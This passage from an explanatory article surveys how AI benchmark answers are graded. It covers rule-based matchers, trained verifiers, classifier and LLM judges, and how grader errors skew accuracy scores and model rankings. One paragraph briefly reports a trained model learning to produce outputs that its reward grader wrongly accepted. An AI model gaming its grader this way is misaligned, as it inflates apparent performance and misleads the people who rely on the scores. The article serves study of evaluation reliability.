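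The same rules do much worse outside mathematics. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify accepted 47 percent of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, gives a range of 0.35 to 0.58 for rule-based matchers on these questions. It also cites a separate test on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, in which a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

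*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 38.5 percent, but it measures something else, the share of rejected answers that two language models both judged correct. The researchers generated four outputs for each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and kept the 226,000 outputs that had a boxed answer and that a rule-based matcher had rejected. The two models then compared each answer with its reference, and both judged 87,000 of them correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with all but one.

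The 38.5 percent is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that the matcher rejected. In the table of 100 invented verdicts near the start, the first share is 7 out of 34, or 21 percent, and the second is 7 out of 70, or 10 percent. The second share can be roughly estimated for Xu and colleagues, who generated about a million outputs. Of the answers the matcher rejected, 139,000 were probably incorrect. If all the other outputs were correct, the matcher rejected about 10 percent of correct answers. The true figure is higher if some of the outputs they set aside were incorrect.

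The most common cause of these false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. The second was formatting, including missing spaces, and the third was notation, such as an interval on one side and an inequality on the other.

### Testing a matcher with rewritten answers

All these studies need a person or a model to label answers as correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by starting from the reference answer. A program rewrites that answer without changing its value, for example by turning ½ into 0.5 or adding a full stop, so the matcher makes an error if it rejects the result as different from the original. The program also makes changes that alter the value, such as adding one, and accepting any of those is an error too. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. They usually apply it to models by rewording the questions, but Xin applied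 it to the graders.

The audit used 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic because sets and intervals are rare in existing benchmarks. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting and collected 307,420 verdicts from four matchers:

- A string cleaner from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted 95.2 percent of the equivalent rewritings.
- A cascade that tries exact strings, then numbers with a tolerance, then SymPy accepted 87.3 percent.
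- Math-Verify accepted 79.9 percent when set to read LaTeX, the notation in which researchers and models usually type formulas.
- Math-Verify accepted 53.8 percent when set to read only plain expressions such as 1/2.

These figures count only the kinds of rewriting that each matcher is supposed to handle. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9 percent of all the equivalent pairs, so a paper that names the library but not the setting leaves out something important about its grader.

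The next table shows the percentage of rewritings that each matcher falsely rejected, by type. A dash means that the matcher isn't claimed to handle the type or that Xin gives no rate for it.

| Type of rewriting | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | String cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces and punctuation | 37.2 | 50.0 | 4.4 |
| Markers around a formula | – | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Sets | 37.5 | – | – |
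| Brackets | 18.7 | – | – |
| Fractions and decimals | – | 19.1 | 25.4 |
| Square roots | 0.2 | – | 35.1 |
| Unreduced fractions | 0.0 | – | – |

The string cleaner handled stray spaces well but mathematics badly. Math-Verify in its LaTeX setting showed nearly the opposite pattern, making no errors on unreduced fractions but rejecting ½ when a full stop or a line break followed it.

Xin concludes that tidying up text is the main problem and the mathematics matters less, because spaces and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures in the LaTeX setting. But that share depends on the mix of tests. Spaces and punctuation made up 15,704 of the 31,266 rewritings for this matcher and sets only 634, while the matcher rejected both types at almost the same rate. Some of the failures may also come from how the audit passed strings to the library. Hugging Face lists spaces and dots among the faults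 that Math-Verify repairs, and warns that it can't read LaTeX unless markers such as dollar signs surround the formula.

As Xin acknowledges, the overall acceptance rates don't predict how many correct answers a matcher would reject in a real benchmark. This is because models don't produce all these variants equally often. The ranking of the matchers also depends on the mix of answers tested. Without the synthetic answers, the string cleaner falls to 87.8 percent, just behind the cascade at 88.3 percent.

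The cascade made a different kind of error. It failed to parse 12.7 percent of the equivalent rewritings, including every set and every unreduced fraction, and so reached no verdict on them. It accepted all the others. A benchmark would usually record such a crash as a 0, which affects the model's score in the same way as a false rejection, but the two faults need different fixes.

The cascade also accepted wrong answers. When Xin added or subtracted one, the cascade rejected all the altered answers if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them if it was 10,000 or more. The other three matchers rejected every altered answer. The cascade accepted them because of the tolerance rule given above, since the difference between 10,000 and 10,001 is 0.01 percent, just within the limit. In a counting problem, an answer that is off by one is wrong, however large the number.

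ModelScope's matcher has the same tolerance, so it should make the same mistake. Yet the Qwen-Math matcher, which comes from the same family of code, had a precision that rounds to 1.00 on all four collections Huang and colleagues used. Real models probably don't often miss a large number by exactly one. Metamorphic tests are good at finding such faults because they don't depend on how often models give the answers that trigger them, but they can't measure how much damage the faults do.

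### Three graders on the same outputs

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how large the damage can be. In its test, two Qwen3 models produced eight outputs for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and each of the 30 in AIME 2024, an American school competition. Three graders scored the same outputs. The first looked for a line beginning "Answer:", the format specified in the prompt, and compared cleaned strings. The second did the same but took a boxed answer if it found no such line. The third was Math-Verify. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each grader accepted.

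| Grader | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, cleaned strings | 18.55 | 35.05 | 5.00 | 2.08 |
| The same, with boxed answers | 78.15 | 71.73 | 73.33 | 76.67 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 94.53 | 75.83 | 80.00 |

Qwen3 learned in training to put its answers in boxes, and often left out the line the prompt asked for. On MATH-500, extracting answers from the boxes raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 59.60 points. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.20 points, which the article attributes to matching symbolically equal answers, such as √8 and 2√2, or (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1.

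But Math-Verify also has its own extractor and string cleaning, so the second step changes more than the comparison. One of the article's examples compares ½ in brackets with ½ without them, which needs no algebra. AIME answers are all whole numbers, so symbolic equality should hardly matter there, and switching to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. This suggests that differences in extraction explain a few of the 18 points and that most of the rest came from answers written in another form. Better string cleaning could have recovered some of those points, but it is unclear how many.

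Math-Verify also made mistakes. The experimenters trained the smaller model to reason more briefly, which also made it more likely to give its answers in plain text on the "Answer:" line, with no box. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 18.55 to 84.97 percent under the strictest grader but fell from 96.35 to 93.00 percent under Math-Verify.

Neither change is strong evidence about the model's mathematical ability. By default, Math-Verify reads only numbers and simple arithmetic outside LaTeX, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn" and "north". The experimenters added a second pass that put the text of the "Answer:" line in a box. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 outputs, or 3.23 percentage points, which accounts for almost all of the apparent decline.

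### Answers in words

Algebra is no help when the answer is a name, a place or a cause of death. Tests of reading comprehension have mostly used exact match and a looser measure of word overlap called *F1*. Let p be the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and q the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer. Then

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

The score is 1 if the two answers contain the same words and 0 if they have none in common. To decide whether the answers match, the evaluator sets a threshold, such as 0.5.

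*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this measure rejecting a correct answer. Asked why a film director died, a model replied that "Anselmo Duarte died due to complications from a stroke". The reference was "stroke". Without the article, the answer has eight words, and only one appears in the reference, so p is 1/8, q is 1 and F1 is 0.22. That is below the threshold, although a human reader marked the answer correct. The measure can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference were "30 April 1916", the answer "29 April 1916" would share two of its three words and pass with an F1 of 0.67.

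The researchers collected answers from eight models on four reading tests and had two annotators mark a sample, with one annotator per answer. They dropped 39 of the 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with the human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. F1 with a threshold of 0.5 reached 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation only to 0.45, and raising it to 0.8 cut the correlation to 0.24.

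These correlations are probably too pessimistic. In the marked sample, none of the answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B exactly matched the reference answers. Yet across all the questions in the study, the model's exact-match score was 61.0 percent on one of the four tests and 34.2 percent on another. The sample therefore seems to contain too many questions on which exact match fails.

The full results still show that exact match can fail almost entirely when a model answers in sentences. On DROP, a test of numerical reasoning about a passage, Mixtral 8x7B matched the reference exactly on 0.1 percent of the questions and had an average F1 of 8.8 percent. A language model that compared the same answers with the references accepted 60.6 percent.

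## Using a model to grade the answer

A language model can recognise that "died due to complications from a stroke" gives the answer "stroke" without a rule for that phrase. Researchers have built four main kinds of language-model grader, which differ in what the model receives and returns.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained extractor | question, output, range of possible answers | the final answer, or a note that there is none |
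| Trained verifier | question, output, reference answer | "correct" or "incorrect" |
| Small text classifier | question, output, reference answer | a probability that the answer is correct |
| General language model | instructions, question, output, reference answer | a verdict, sometimes after some reasoning |

If the calculator output ends with "the school owes twelve hundred dollars", an extractor can find the amount, but a matcher still has to determine that it equals 1200. The other three designs take the reference answer as input and do the extraction and matching in one step.

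### Extractors and verifiers

xFinder is the trained extractor that Molfese and colleagues compared with their text patterns. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, trained 19 versions of it, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 outputs. GPT-4 labelled the final answer in each output twice, using two different prompts. People then relabelled all the mathematics questions and every output on which the two labels differed. If an output doesn't settle on an answer, xFinder returns "[No valid answer]".

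On benchmarks outside the training data, the smallest version of xFinder extracted the answer correctly from 93.42 percent of outputs. The best of three pattern-based programs, which handled only option letters and mathematics, did so for 74.38 percent. The gap was smaller after a matcher had compared the extracted answers with the reference answers, because a failed extraction does not change the verdict if the answer was wrong anyway. At that stage, an 8-billion-parameter xFinder gave the right verdict on 97.61 percent of outputs and the pattern-based program on 88.70 percent.

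These figures are now mainly of historical interest. When asked to judge the same outputs directly, GPT-4 was right on at most 88.42 percent, which made a specially trained model look necessary. General models have since become better judges, and the outputs they grade have become much longer.

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) dropped the separate extraction step because long reasoning traces contain many intermediate results. xVerify reads the whole output and returns only a verdict. Its 43,204 training examples include rewritten answers, such as options with Roman numerals and equivalent forms of a formula, to teach it to ignore differences in form. The table gives results, in percent, on 6,468 examples from seven benchmarks outside the training data.

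| Grader | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, mathematics | F1, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 55.53 | 87.68 | 64.18 |
| GPT-4o | 96.18 | 94.76 | 87.91 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.53 | 91.94 | 80.00 |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 96.65 | 95.74 | 90.20 |

Math-Verify's overall figure means little because three of the four question types don't have mathematical answers. Every grader's accuracy on mathematics is inflated because most of the answers being graded were wrong. The published figures for one very strict matcher imply that at most 22 percent were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would score at least 78 percent.

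F1 gives no credit for such blanket rejection. It uses the same formula as the word-overlap measure in the previous section, with precision and recall in place of p and q. By this measure, the smallest xVerify is clearly worse than GPT-4o at grading mathematics answers, while the 14-billion-parameter version is slightly better.

### A small classifier and its larger rivals

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a much smaller model. Their BERT-as-a-Judge, released in April 2026, is built on EuroBERT, a 210-million-parameter *encoder*, meaning a model that reads text but doesn't write any. It returns a number between 0 and 1, and the answer counts as correct if the number is above 0.5.

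The grading model was trained on about a million examples from seven benchmarks, using outputs from 36 models. Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a much larger language model from NVIDIA, supplied the labels. Training took about 20 hours of GPU time, and grading one output takes about a fifth of a second on an Apple M1 processor.

The next table shows how often each grader agreed with Nemotron's labels, in percent. The "patterns" column combines a text pattern with a matcher: exact match for option letters, Math-Verify for mathematics and word overlap for reading tests.

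| Benchmark | In the training data | Patterns | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | yes | 88.1 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| GPQA | no | 68.0 | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | yes | 73.3 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| AIME 2024 | no | 87.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 89.8 |
| SQuAD-v2 (reading) | yes | 72.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| DROP (reading) | no | 77.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 88.2 |

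On MATH, the classifier scores 20 points higher than the patterns and matches judges about 60 times its size. The patterns appear to do reasonably well on AIME only because about 80 percent of the outputs there were wrong.

The classifier was trained on Nemotron's labels, and this table tests it against other labels from Nemotron. That may explain why it beats both larger judges by eight points on SQuAD-v2 but trails them on DROP. Whether an answer to a reading question counts as correct depends partly on convention, and the classifier's training data reflected Nemotron's conventions for SQuAD-v2.

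People agreed with Nemotron on 97.5 percent of a sample, and on 98.6 percent for MATH. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate accuracy against human labels, A_H, from accuracy against Nemotron's labels, A_S, and the rate ρ at which people agree with Nemotron:

A_H = (2ρ − 1) × A_S + (1 − ρ)

For MATH, this lowers the classifier's score from 93.7 to about 92.5 percent and the patterns' score from 73.3 to about 72.6 percent, so the gap hardly changes. The formula assumes that the classifier is no more likely to agree with Nemotron when Nemotron is right than when it is wrong, which is hard to guarantee for a classifier that learned from Nemotron.

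A general language model can grade answers from instructions alone. Nemotron's instructions were to disregard the reasoning, decide whether the final answer meant the same as the reference, use no outside knowledge and finish with "True" or "False". Instructions alone work badly with very small models. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with Nemotron on only 50.2 percent of MMLU outputs, though training on the classifier's data raised that to 94.3 percent. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, larger judges did little better.

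Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict didn't help in this study either. Chen and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o. Reasoning raised the cost of grading one test set from $13.09 to $20.15. Accuracy rose by about half a point on that set but fell slightly on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

Judge models trained to score answers rather than give a yes-or-no verdict do much worse. JudgeLM scores an answer from 1 to 10, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted anything above 5 as correct. Even its 33-billion-parameter version agreed with Nemotron on only 66.6 percent of MMLU outputs. Chen and colleagues found similar weakness in several such models and argue that applying a threshold to a quality score is an unreliable way to get a verdict.

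### Rules first, then a model

A rule-based matcher rarely accepts a wrong mathematical answer, so a model could review only the answers the matcher rejects. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025), another version of the study behind the recall figures in the previous section, reports a test of this combination on the same four mathematics collections, with GPT-4o's labels as the standard. The table shows precision and recall in percent, as a simple average over the collections and for Skywork-OR1, the hardest of them. The first model is a general one, and the other two are trained verifiers.

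| Grader | Precision, average | Recall, average | Precision, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5 | 92.9 | 98.8 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B alone | 97.5 | 76.1 | 94.8 | 72.1 |
| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 90.3 |
| xVerify-3B alone | 99.3 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 92.5 |
| Math-Verify, then xVerify-3B | 99.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
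| general-verifier alone | 99.1 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The combination accepts an answer if either grader accepts it, so its recall should be at least as high as the better grader's. The gain is largest for the small DeepSeek model, which rejected almost a quarter of the correct answers when used alone. Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to "overthinking", in which a small model reasons its way to the wrong verdict on an easy case. Math-Verify settles most of those cases before they reach the model.

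But the combination also accepts every wrong answer that either grader accepts. Huang and colleagues write that its precision stays above 98 percent, which is true of most of their results but not of several on Skywork-OR1. For every 1,000 correct answers in that collection, Math-Verify alone rejects 123 and also accepts about 11 wrong answers. Adding the DeepSeek model lowers false rejections to 97 but raises false acceptances to about 44, so total errors rise slightly. Adding general-verifier instead lowers false rejections to 24 and raises false acceptances to about 20, so total errors fall substantially.

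The answers left for the model are harder to grade because the easy ones have already been dealt with. On the rejected answers alone, general-verifier averaged 0.90 precision and 0.86 recall, so about one in ten of the rejections it overturned were correct.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried a combination that takes less compute, running the classifier on an output only if the patterns found no answer in it. Its accuracy on reading tests was 75.2 percent, compared with 73.0 for patterns alone and 89.2 for the classifier alone. Most of the errors on these tests came from answers that the patterns had extracted but the matcher had wrongly rejected, and the combination never sends those to the classifier.

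### How model graders go wrong

A judge model only has to compare an answer with the reference, but it may try to solve the question instead. If its own solution is wrong, it can reject a correct answer that matches the reference. Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, "You do not need to answer the question itself." For their untrained judges, they left the question out entirely to reduce overthinking.

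Leaving out the question makes grading less accurate when the answer can't be understood without it. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their classifier without the questions, its accuracy stayed at 93.9 percent on mathematics but fell from 89.2 to 84.2 percent on reading tests.

Another experiment suggests how much less accurate a judge would be if it relied on its own solutions. When Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, removed the reference answer from the prompt, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8 to 78.9 percent, on a test where guessing would score 50.

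A judge can also credit an answer that was not the model's final one. A long output may contain the reference value as an intermediate result or as one of several candidates, and a judge given the reference can pick that value out. Long outputs with several valid steps or partial answers accounted for 22 percent of the disagreements between Nemotron and the human annotators. An extractor like xFinder is partly protected because it is not given the reference, but outputs that contradict themselves are difficult for it too.

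### A judge that accepted too much

The October 2026 study *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* shows how inaccurate a judge model can be on questions that look easy to grade. The researchers asked ten models questions from three benchmarks in six languages. They graded the outputs with M-Prometheus-14B, an open multilingual model that scores each one from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as correct.

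To check the judge, they drew one random output for each combination of benchmark, model, question language and requested answer language, and rated these themselves without seeing the judge's marks. They left out one model, whose outputs they later regenerated. Of the remaining 972 outputs, 37 were impossible to judge.

The judge did worst on MMMLU, a translated version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. It accepted 66.0 percent of the sampled outputs, while the reviewers accepted 37.9 percent. Its specificity was 0.526, so it accepted almost half of the outputs that the reviewers had rejected. In 55 cases the output gave the wrong option.

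Part of the 28-point difference arises because the reviewers also rejected outputs that had the right letter but a wrong justification. A text pattern that compared only the letters accepted about 52 percent of outputs. Even by that measure, the judge accepted about 14 percentage points too many.

The pattern agreed with the reviewers' reading of the chosen option on 98.1 percent of outputs. This figure may be slightly high, because the researchers settled the extraction rules after the ratings were complete. They went back to pattern matching for MMMLU and kept the judge for the two benchmarks with free-text answers. The judge was too strict on those two, with acceptance rates 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points below the reviewers'.

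With the judge's verdicts, the study would have reached a different conclusion about language. Models were 19.8 points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones when patterns did the scoring, but only 3.8 points more accurate according to the judge. If a judge accepts a share r of correct answers and a share w of wrong ones, a true accuracy p appears as

rp + w(1 − p)

and the difference between two languages shrinks by the factor r − w. In the sample, r was about 0.96 and w about 0.47, which would cut the gap roughly in half, to 10 points. It shrank much further, so the judge was probably also more lenient on Hindi questions than on English ones. The 19.8 points are themselves an upper bound on the effect of language, because many of the Hindi questions had badly translated options.

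This is strong evidence against using an unchecked judge, but weaker evidence against judges in general. M-Prometheus is one of the models that give marks. Chen and colleagues tested a related family, Prometheus 2, on multiple-choice outputs. Its 7-billion-parameter version graded 75.41 percent of them correctly, compared with 96.75 percent for GPT-4o.

A grader can score well on a fixed set of outputs and still have weaknesses. Huang and colleagues used graders to train a model, rewarding it whenever the grader accepted its answer. One grader, which they had trained themselves, scored better on the fixed test set than the model it was built from. But the model being rewarded learned to produce outputs that this grader wrongly accepted. In a separate test with deliberately misleading outputs, most model graders accepted some, but xVerify accepted hardly any.

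### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two unrelated groups have each published a benchmark for graders called VerifyBench. The one by Yan and colleagues covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning. *VerifyBench* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) covers university-level and competition questions in science and mathematics. In both, people decided which answers were correct. The last two rows show the same judges' percentage accuracy on each benchmark.

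| | Yan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000, from 41 sources | 3,989, in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology |
| Outputs | one correct and one wrong per question, from 22 models | one per question, all from QwQ-32B |
| Share correct | 50 percent | 45 percent |
| What the researchers varied | whether the judge saw the reference | whether the judge saw the full output, and how much it could write |
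| Qwen3-8B | 94.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 84.7 |

The same judges score about ten points lower on the second benchmark, whose outputs average 4,553 tokens and use the notation of four sciences. Li and colleagues also gave every judge the prompt written for xVerify, which may have disadvantaged the general models. A claim that a grader "scores 90 percent on VerifyBench" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the researchers who made the benchmark.

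On the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, Math-Verify scored 45.9 percent overall and 8.6 percent on answers in words. A matcher that rejected every answer would have scored 50 percent. Math-Verify probably fell below that because the researchers counted a failure to parse as an error even when the answer was wrong, whereas an ordinary evaluation would correctly give that answer a 0. The comparison is fairer on numerical answers, where Math-Verify scored 83.6 percent and Qwen3-32B scored 97.6 percent. The judges made mistakes most often on unsimplified formulas and on answers with several parts, which some judges rejected because the parts came in a different order.

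Yan and colleagues also built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 outputs on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored highest, at 72.6 percent, but 709 of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70.9 percent. Because the set contains only outputs that judges disagreed on, it is a poor guide to everyday accuracy, but it does suggest that when strong judges disagree, those that accept the answer are usually wrong.

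The benchmark by Li and colleagues is more useful for comparing trained verifiers with general models. When both could see the full output and write up to 4,000 tokens, the trained verifier xVerify-8B had 90.1 percent accuracy and 85.5 percent recall, while the general model Qwen3-14B had 91.1 percent accuracy and 93.7 percent recall. Since 45 percent of the answers were correct, these figures imply a specificity of about 94 percent for xVerify and 89 percent for Qwen3-14B. xVerify therefore accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones. Models that reason before judging need enough tokens to do so, and they returned no valid verdicts when limited to eight.

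### When rules win and when models win

Rules are a better choice than a judge model when the answer comes from a short list and the model being tested reliably puts it where the program looks. They cost almost nothing to run and always grade the same text the same way. In the multilingual study, the rules found an option letter in nearly all the MMMLU outputs, so a judge could have recovered few additional answers and would have had many chances to make mistakes.

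Even then, the rule must be well designed. The pattern-matching rule that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used reached only 88.8 percent on multiple-choice questions, while their classifier reached 97.7 percent. The rule kept everything after "Final answer:" and required an exact match, so it would reject "A) Europe" when the reference was "A". A slightly better rule could fix that error without a model.

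Models grade better than rules when nobody can list the acceptable forms in advance, as with causes of death or a chemistry answer that could be written "sodium chloride" or "NaCl". On reading tests, models did better by 16 points. In mathematics, applying rules first and then a well-trained verifier gave the best results, while a weak second grader did about as much harm as good on the hardest problems.

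Whichever of these choices evaluators make, they still need to check the grader on each benchmark separately. M-Prometheus was too generous with multiple-choice answers and too strict with free-text ones in the same study, so checking only one kind would have misled evaluators about its errors on the other.

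## Testing a grader against people, and what its errors do to scores

A comparison with human readers can prove more or less about a grader, depending on what the readers had to decide and which outputs they saw. Many papers give these details only in an appendix.

### What the annotators decide

Researchers can ask an annotator three different questions, and each can reveal different errors.

| Question | What the annotator needs | Errors it can reveal |
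|---|---|---|
| Which answer did the model give? | the question and the output | extraction |
| Does that answer match the reference? | the reference as well | extraction and matching |
| Is that answer correct? | enough expertise to solve the problem | extraction, matching and wrong references |

In most studies of graders, people judge whether a response matches the reference answer, not whether it is correct, because almost anyone can compare two answers but checking a physics calculation may mean redoing it.

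The instructions also have to cover outputs that contain no valid answer. Excluding them can make a grader look better than it is. If an extractor took a random letter from each of the 29 such outputs that Molfese and colleagues found, about seven would match the reference by chance. A study that dropped these outputs would miss all of those false acceptances.

Having two people read some of the same outputs also helps, because human mistakes can look like grader mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,200 answers are correct, the grader is perfect, and a single annotator misreads 1 percent of the outputs. The annotator then marks nine correct answers as wrong and three wrong answers as correct. Because the grader accepts those nine, it appears to have accepted 9 of the 306 answers marked wrong, and its measured specificity is 0.97 instead of 1. A second reader would catch most of these mistakes.

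### Choosing the outputs

A grader's errors vary with the model and the test, so a sample should include enough outputs from every combination the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Recall depends only on the correct answers in the sample and specificity only on the wrong ones, so the total number of outputs can overstate how precisely either rate is measured. The invented grader described earlier accepted 63 of 70 correct answers and rejected 27 of 30 wrong ones. Both rates are 0.90, but a standard 95 percent interval runs from 0.81 to 0.95 for recall and from 0.74 to 0.97 for specificity.

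Rule-based matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so researchers may want to read a larger share of the rejections than of the acceptances. If they do, they need to weight the results. Suppose a grader accepted 800 of 1,000 outputs, and people read 100 acceptances and 100 rejections and find that 99 of the accepted answers and 30 of the rejected ones are correct. Each accepted output in the sample represents eight and each rejected one represents two, so the grader accepted about 792 correct answers and rejected about 60. Its recall is therefore about 93 percent. Without weighting, researchers would divide 99 by 129 and get 77 percent.

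### A comparison on 1,200 outputs

The appendix to *EuroLLM-22B* describes a small validation study. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four tests and collected answers from three models, which gave 1,200 outputs. In every prompt, they asked the model to finish with "the answer is X". An annotator read each output once and marked whether its answer matched the reference. The researchers then compared these marks with those of two graders. One grader used text patterns that another laboratory had written for its own model, and the other averaged the verdicts of three large judge models.

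Each cell in the table shows the model's accuracy in percent, first as graded by the patterns and then as graded by the annotator.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 89 | 79 / 85 | 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66 | 59 / 73 | 59 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92 | 59 / 90 | 82 / 93 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42 / 50 | 54 / 62 | 46 / 46 |

The judges' average never differed from the annotator's figure by more than two points. The patterns gave Gemma exactly the right score on three tests but scored the other two models far too low on GSM8K. The annotator scored the three models within three points of each other on that test, while the patterns put Gemma more than 20 points ahead. According to the report, Gemma kept more closely to the requested format, and the patterns couldn't handle all the bold type, italics and boxes that models put around their answers.

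The report measures agreement with the annotator by correlation, which ranged across cells from 0.97 to 1.00 for the judges and from 0.34 to 1.00 for the patterns.

A correlation doesn't show which way a grader errs, but here it is possible to work that out. For Llama on GSM8K, suppose that all 57 answers the patterns accepted were among the 92 that the annotator accepted. The patterns then rejected 35 correct answers and all 8 wrong ones, and the correlation is

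(57 × 8 − 0 × 35) / √(57 × 43 × 92 × 8) ≈ 0.34

which is the published value. The same assumption reproduces the published correlation in all 12 cells, so the patterns made no false acceptances at all. They rejected 128 of the 885 answers that the annotator accepted, for an overall recall of 0.86. By model, recall was 0.80 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.96 for Gemma.

Like kappa, correlation depends on how many answers are correct. The patterns had higher recall for Gemma on GSM8K (0.88) than for Llama on GPQA Diamond (0.84), but the correlation was lower for Gemma (0.59 versus 0.85). Gemma got only seven GSM8K questions wrong, and when so few answers are wrong, a handful of false rejections lowers the correlation sharply.

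The patterns accepted none of the 315 wrong answers, which suggests an overall false acceptance rate below about 1 percent. But Llama gave only eight wrong answers on GSM8K, and accepting none of those is compatible with a rate as high as 31 percent. The report also points out that Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen on MMLU when graded by the patterns, but five points lower when graded by the annotator. The patterns therefore ranked the two models wrongly on these 100 questions, though a five-point lead on so few questions is weak evidence that Qwen is better on MMLU as a whole.

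### Letting a model label most of the outputs

Human reading is slow, so researchers often have a strong model label all the outputs and people check a small part of its labels. They then compare the grader's labels with the model's. The recall figures from Huang and colleagues were obtained this way with GPT-4o as the strong model, and the results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues with Nemotron.

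Nemotron matched 97.5 percent of the 3,212 human labels, with a sampling error of about half a point either way. Agreement ranged from 96.3 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 99.4 percent on AIME 2025.

A check like this can separate graders that are far apart. On multiple-choice tests, the patterns disagreed with Nemotron on 11.2 percent of outputs, the classifier on 2.3 percent, and people on about 3.2 percent. If all of Nemotron's mistakes had counted against the patterns, the patterns would agree with people on 92.0 percent of outputs. If they had all favoured the classifier, it would agree with people on 94.5 percent. So the classifier is better even under the assumptions least favourable to it. But the check can't rank graders that are a percentage point apart, such as the classifier and the larger judges on MMLU.

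The overall agreement is also weak evidence about any single model. Spread evenly over 36 models, 3,212 labels come to about 89 each, with two expected disagreements. Nemotron could be unusually strict with one model and barely change the overall agreement. On GPQA, Apertus-8B scored 5.8 points higher when graded with the patterns than with Nemotron. A program rarely makes mistakes when comparing two letters, so Nemotron may have rejected a number of this model's correct answers.

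### How errors change a score

The formula used above for M-Prometheus applies to any grader. The share of correct answers it accepts is its recall, and the share of wrong answers it accepts is one minus its specificity, so

observed accuracy = true accuracy × recall + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

For the invented grader, this is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66, the score it reported.

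The same grader can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its scores are too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75 percent, because those models give many wrong answers that the judge can mistakenly accept, and too low for models whose true accuracy is above 75 percent.

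If a grader has the same recall and specificity for two models, it shrinks the gap between their scores but keeps them in the right order. The order can change if recall or specificity differs between the models. Suppose a grader never accepts a wrong answer. Model A has a true accuracy of 80 percent and writes its answers neatly, so the grader's recall is 0.98. Model B has a true accuracy of 85 percent but formats its answers less predictably, so recall is 0.86. The grader would score A at about 78 percent and B at about 73 percent, reversing their order.

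| | True accuracy | Recall | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.98 | 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% |
| Model B | 85% | 0.86 | 0.85 × 0.86 = 73.1% |

Model B is five points better but appears 5.3 points worse. Any recall below about 0.92 for model B would have reversed their ranking. In the EuroLLM comparison, recall differed by more than this between Gemma and the other two models.

### Points and places lost by 36 models

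Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the effect on real rankings. They graded 36 models on 15 tests with text patterns adapted from the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, and compared the scores with those from Nemotron's labels. They also separated points lost because the patterns found no answer from points lost because the matcher rejected the answer they found. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the tests of each type. A negative loss means the patterns gave the higher score.

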